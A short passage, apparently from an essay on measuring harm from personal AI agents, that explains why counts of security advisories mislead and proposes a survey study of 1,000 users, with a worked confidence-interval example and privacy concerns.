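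Publicity has a different effect on reports of security flaws. The number of advisories depends on how hard researchers look for flaws, so it could double without any more people being harmed. It could also fall while criminals exploited a flaw that nobody had reported.

A modest study could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers could recruit 1,000 randomly chosen users, count their agents' actions for three months and ask them every week about lost data, unwanted messages and unexpected bills. If ten of them lost data, the estimated rate would be 1% per quarter, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The study would still miss thefts that left no trace, and it would be too small to measure the rate of rare disasters. The main obstacle would be privacy, because a record of a personal agent's actions would reveal much about its user's life.
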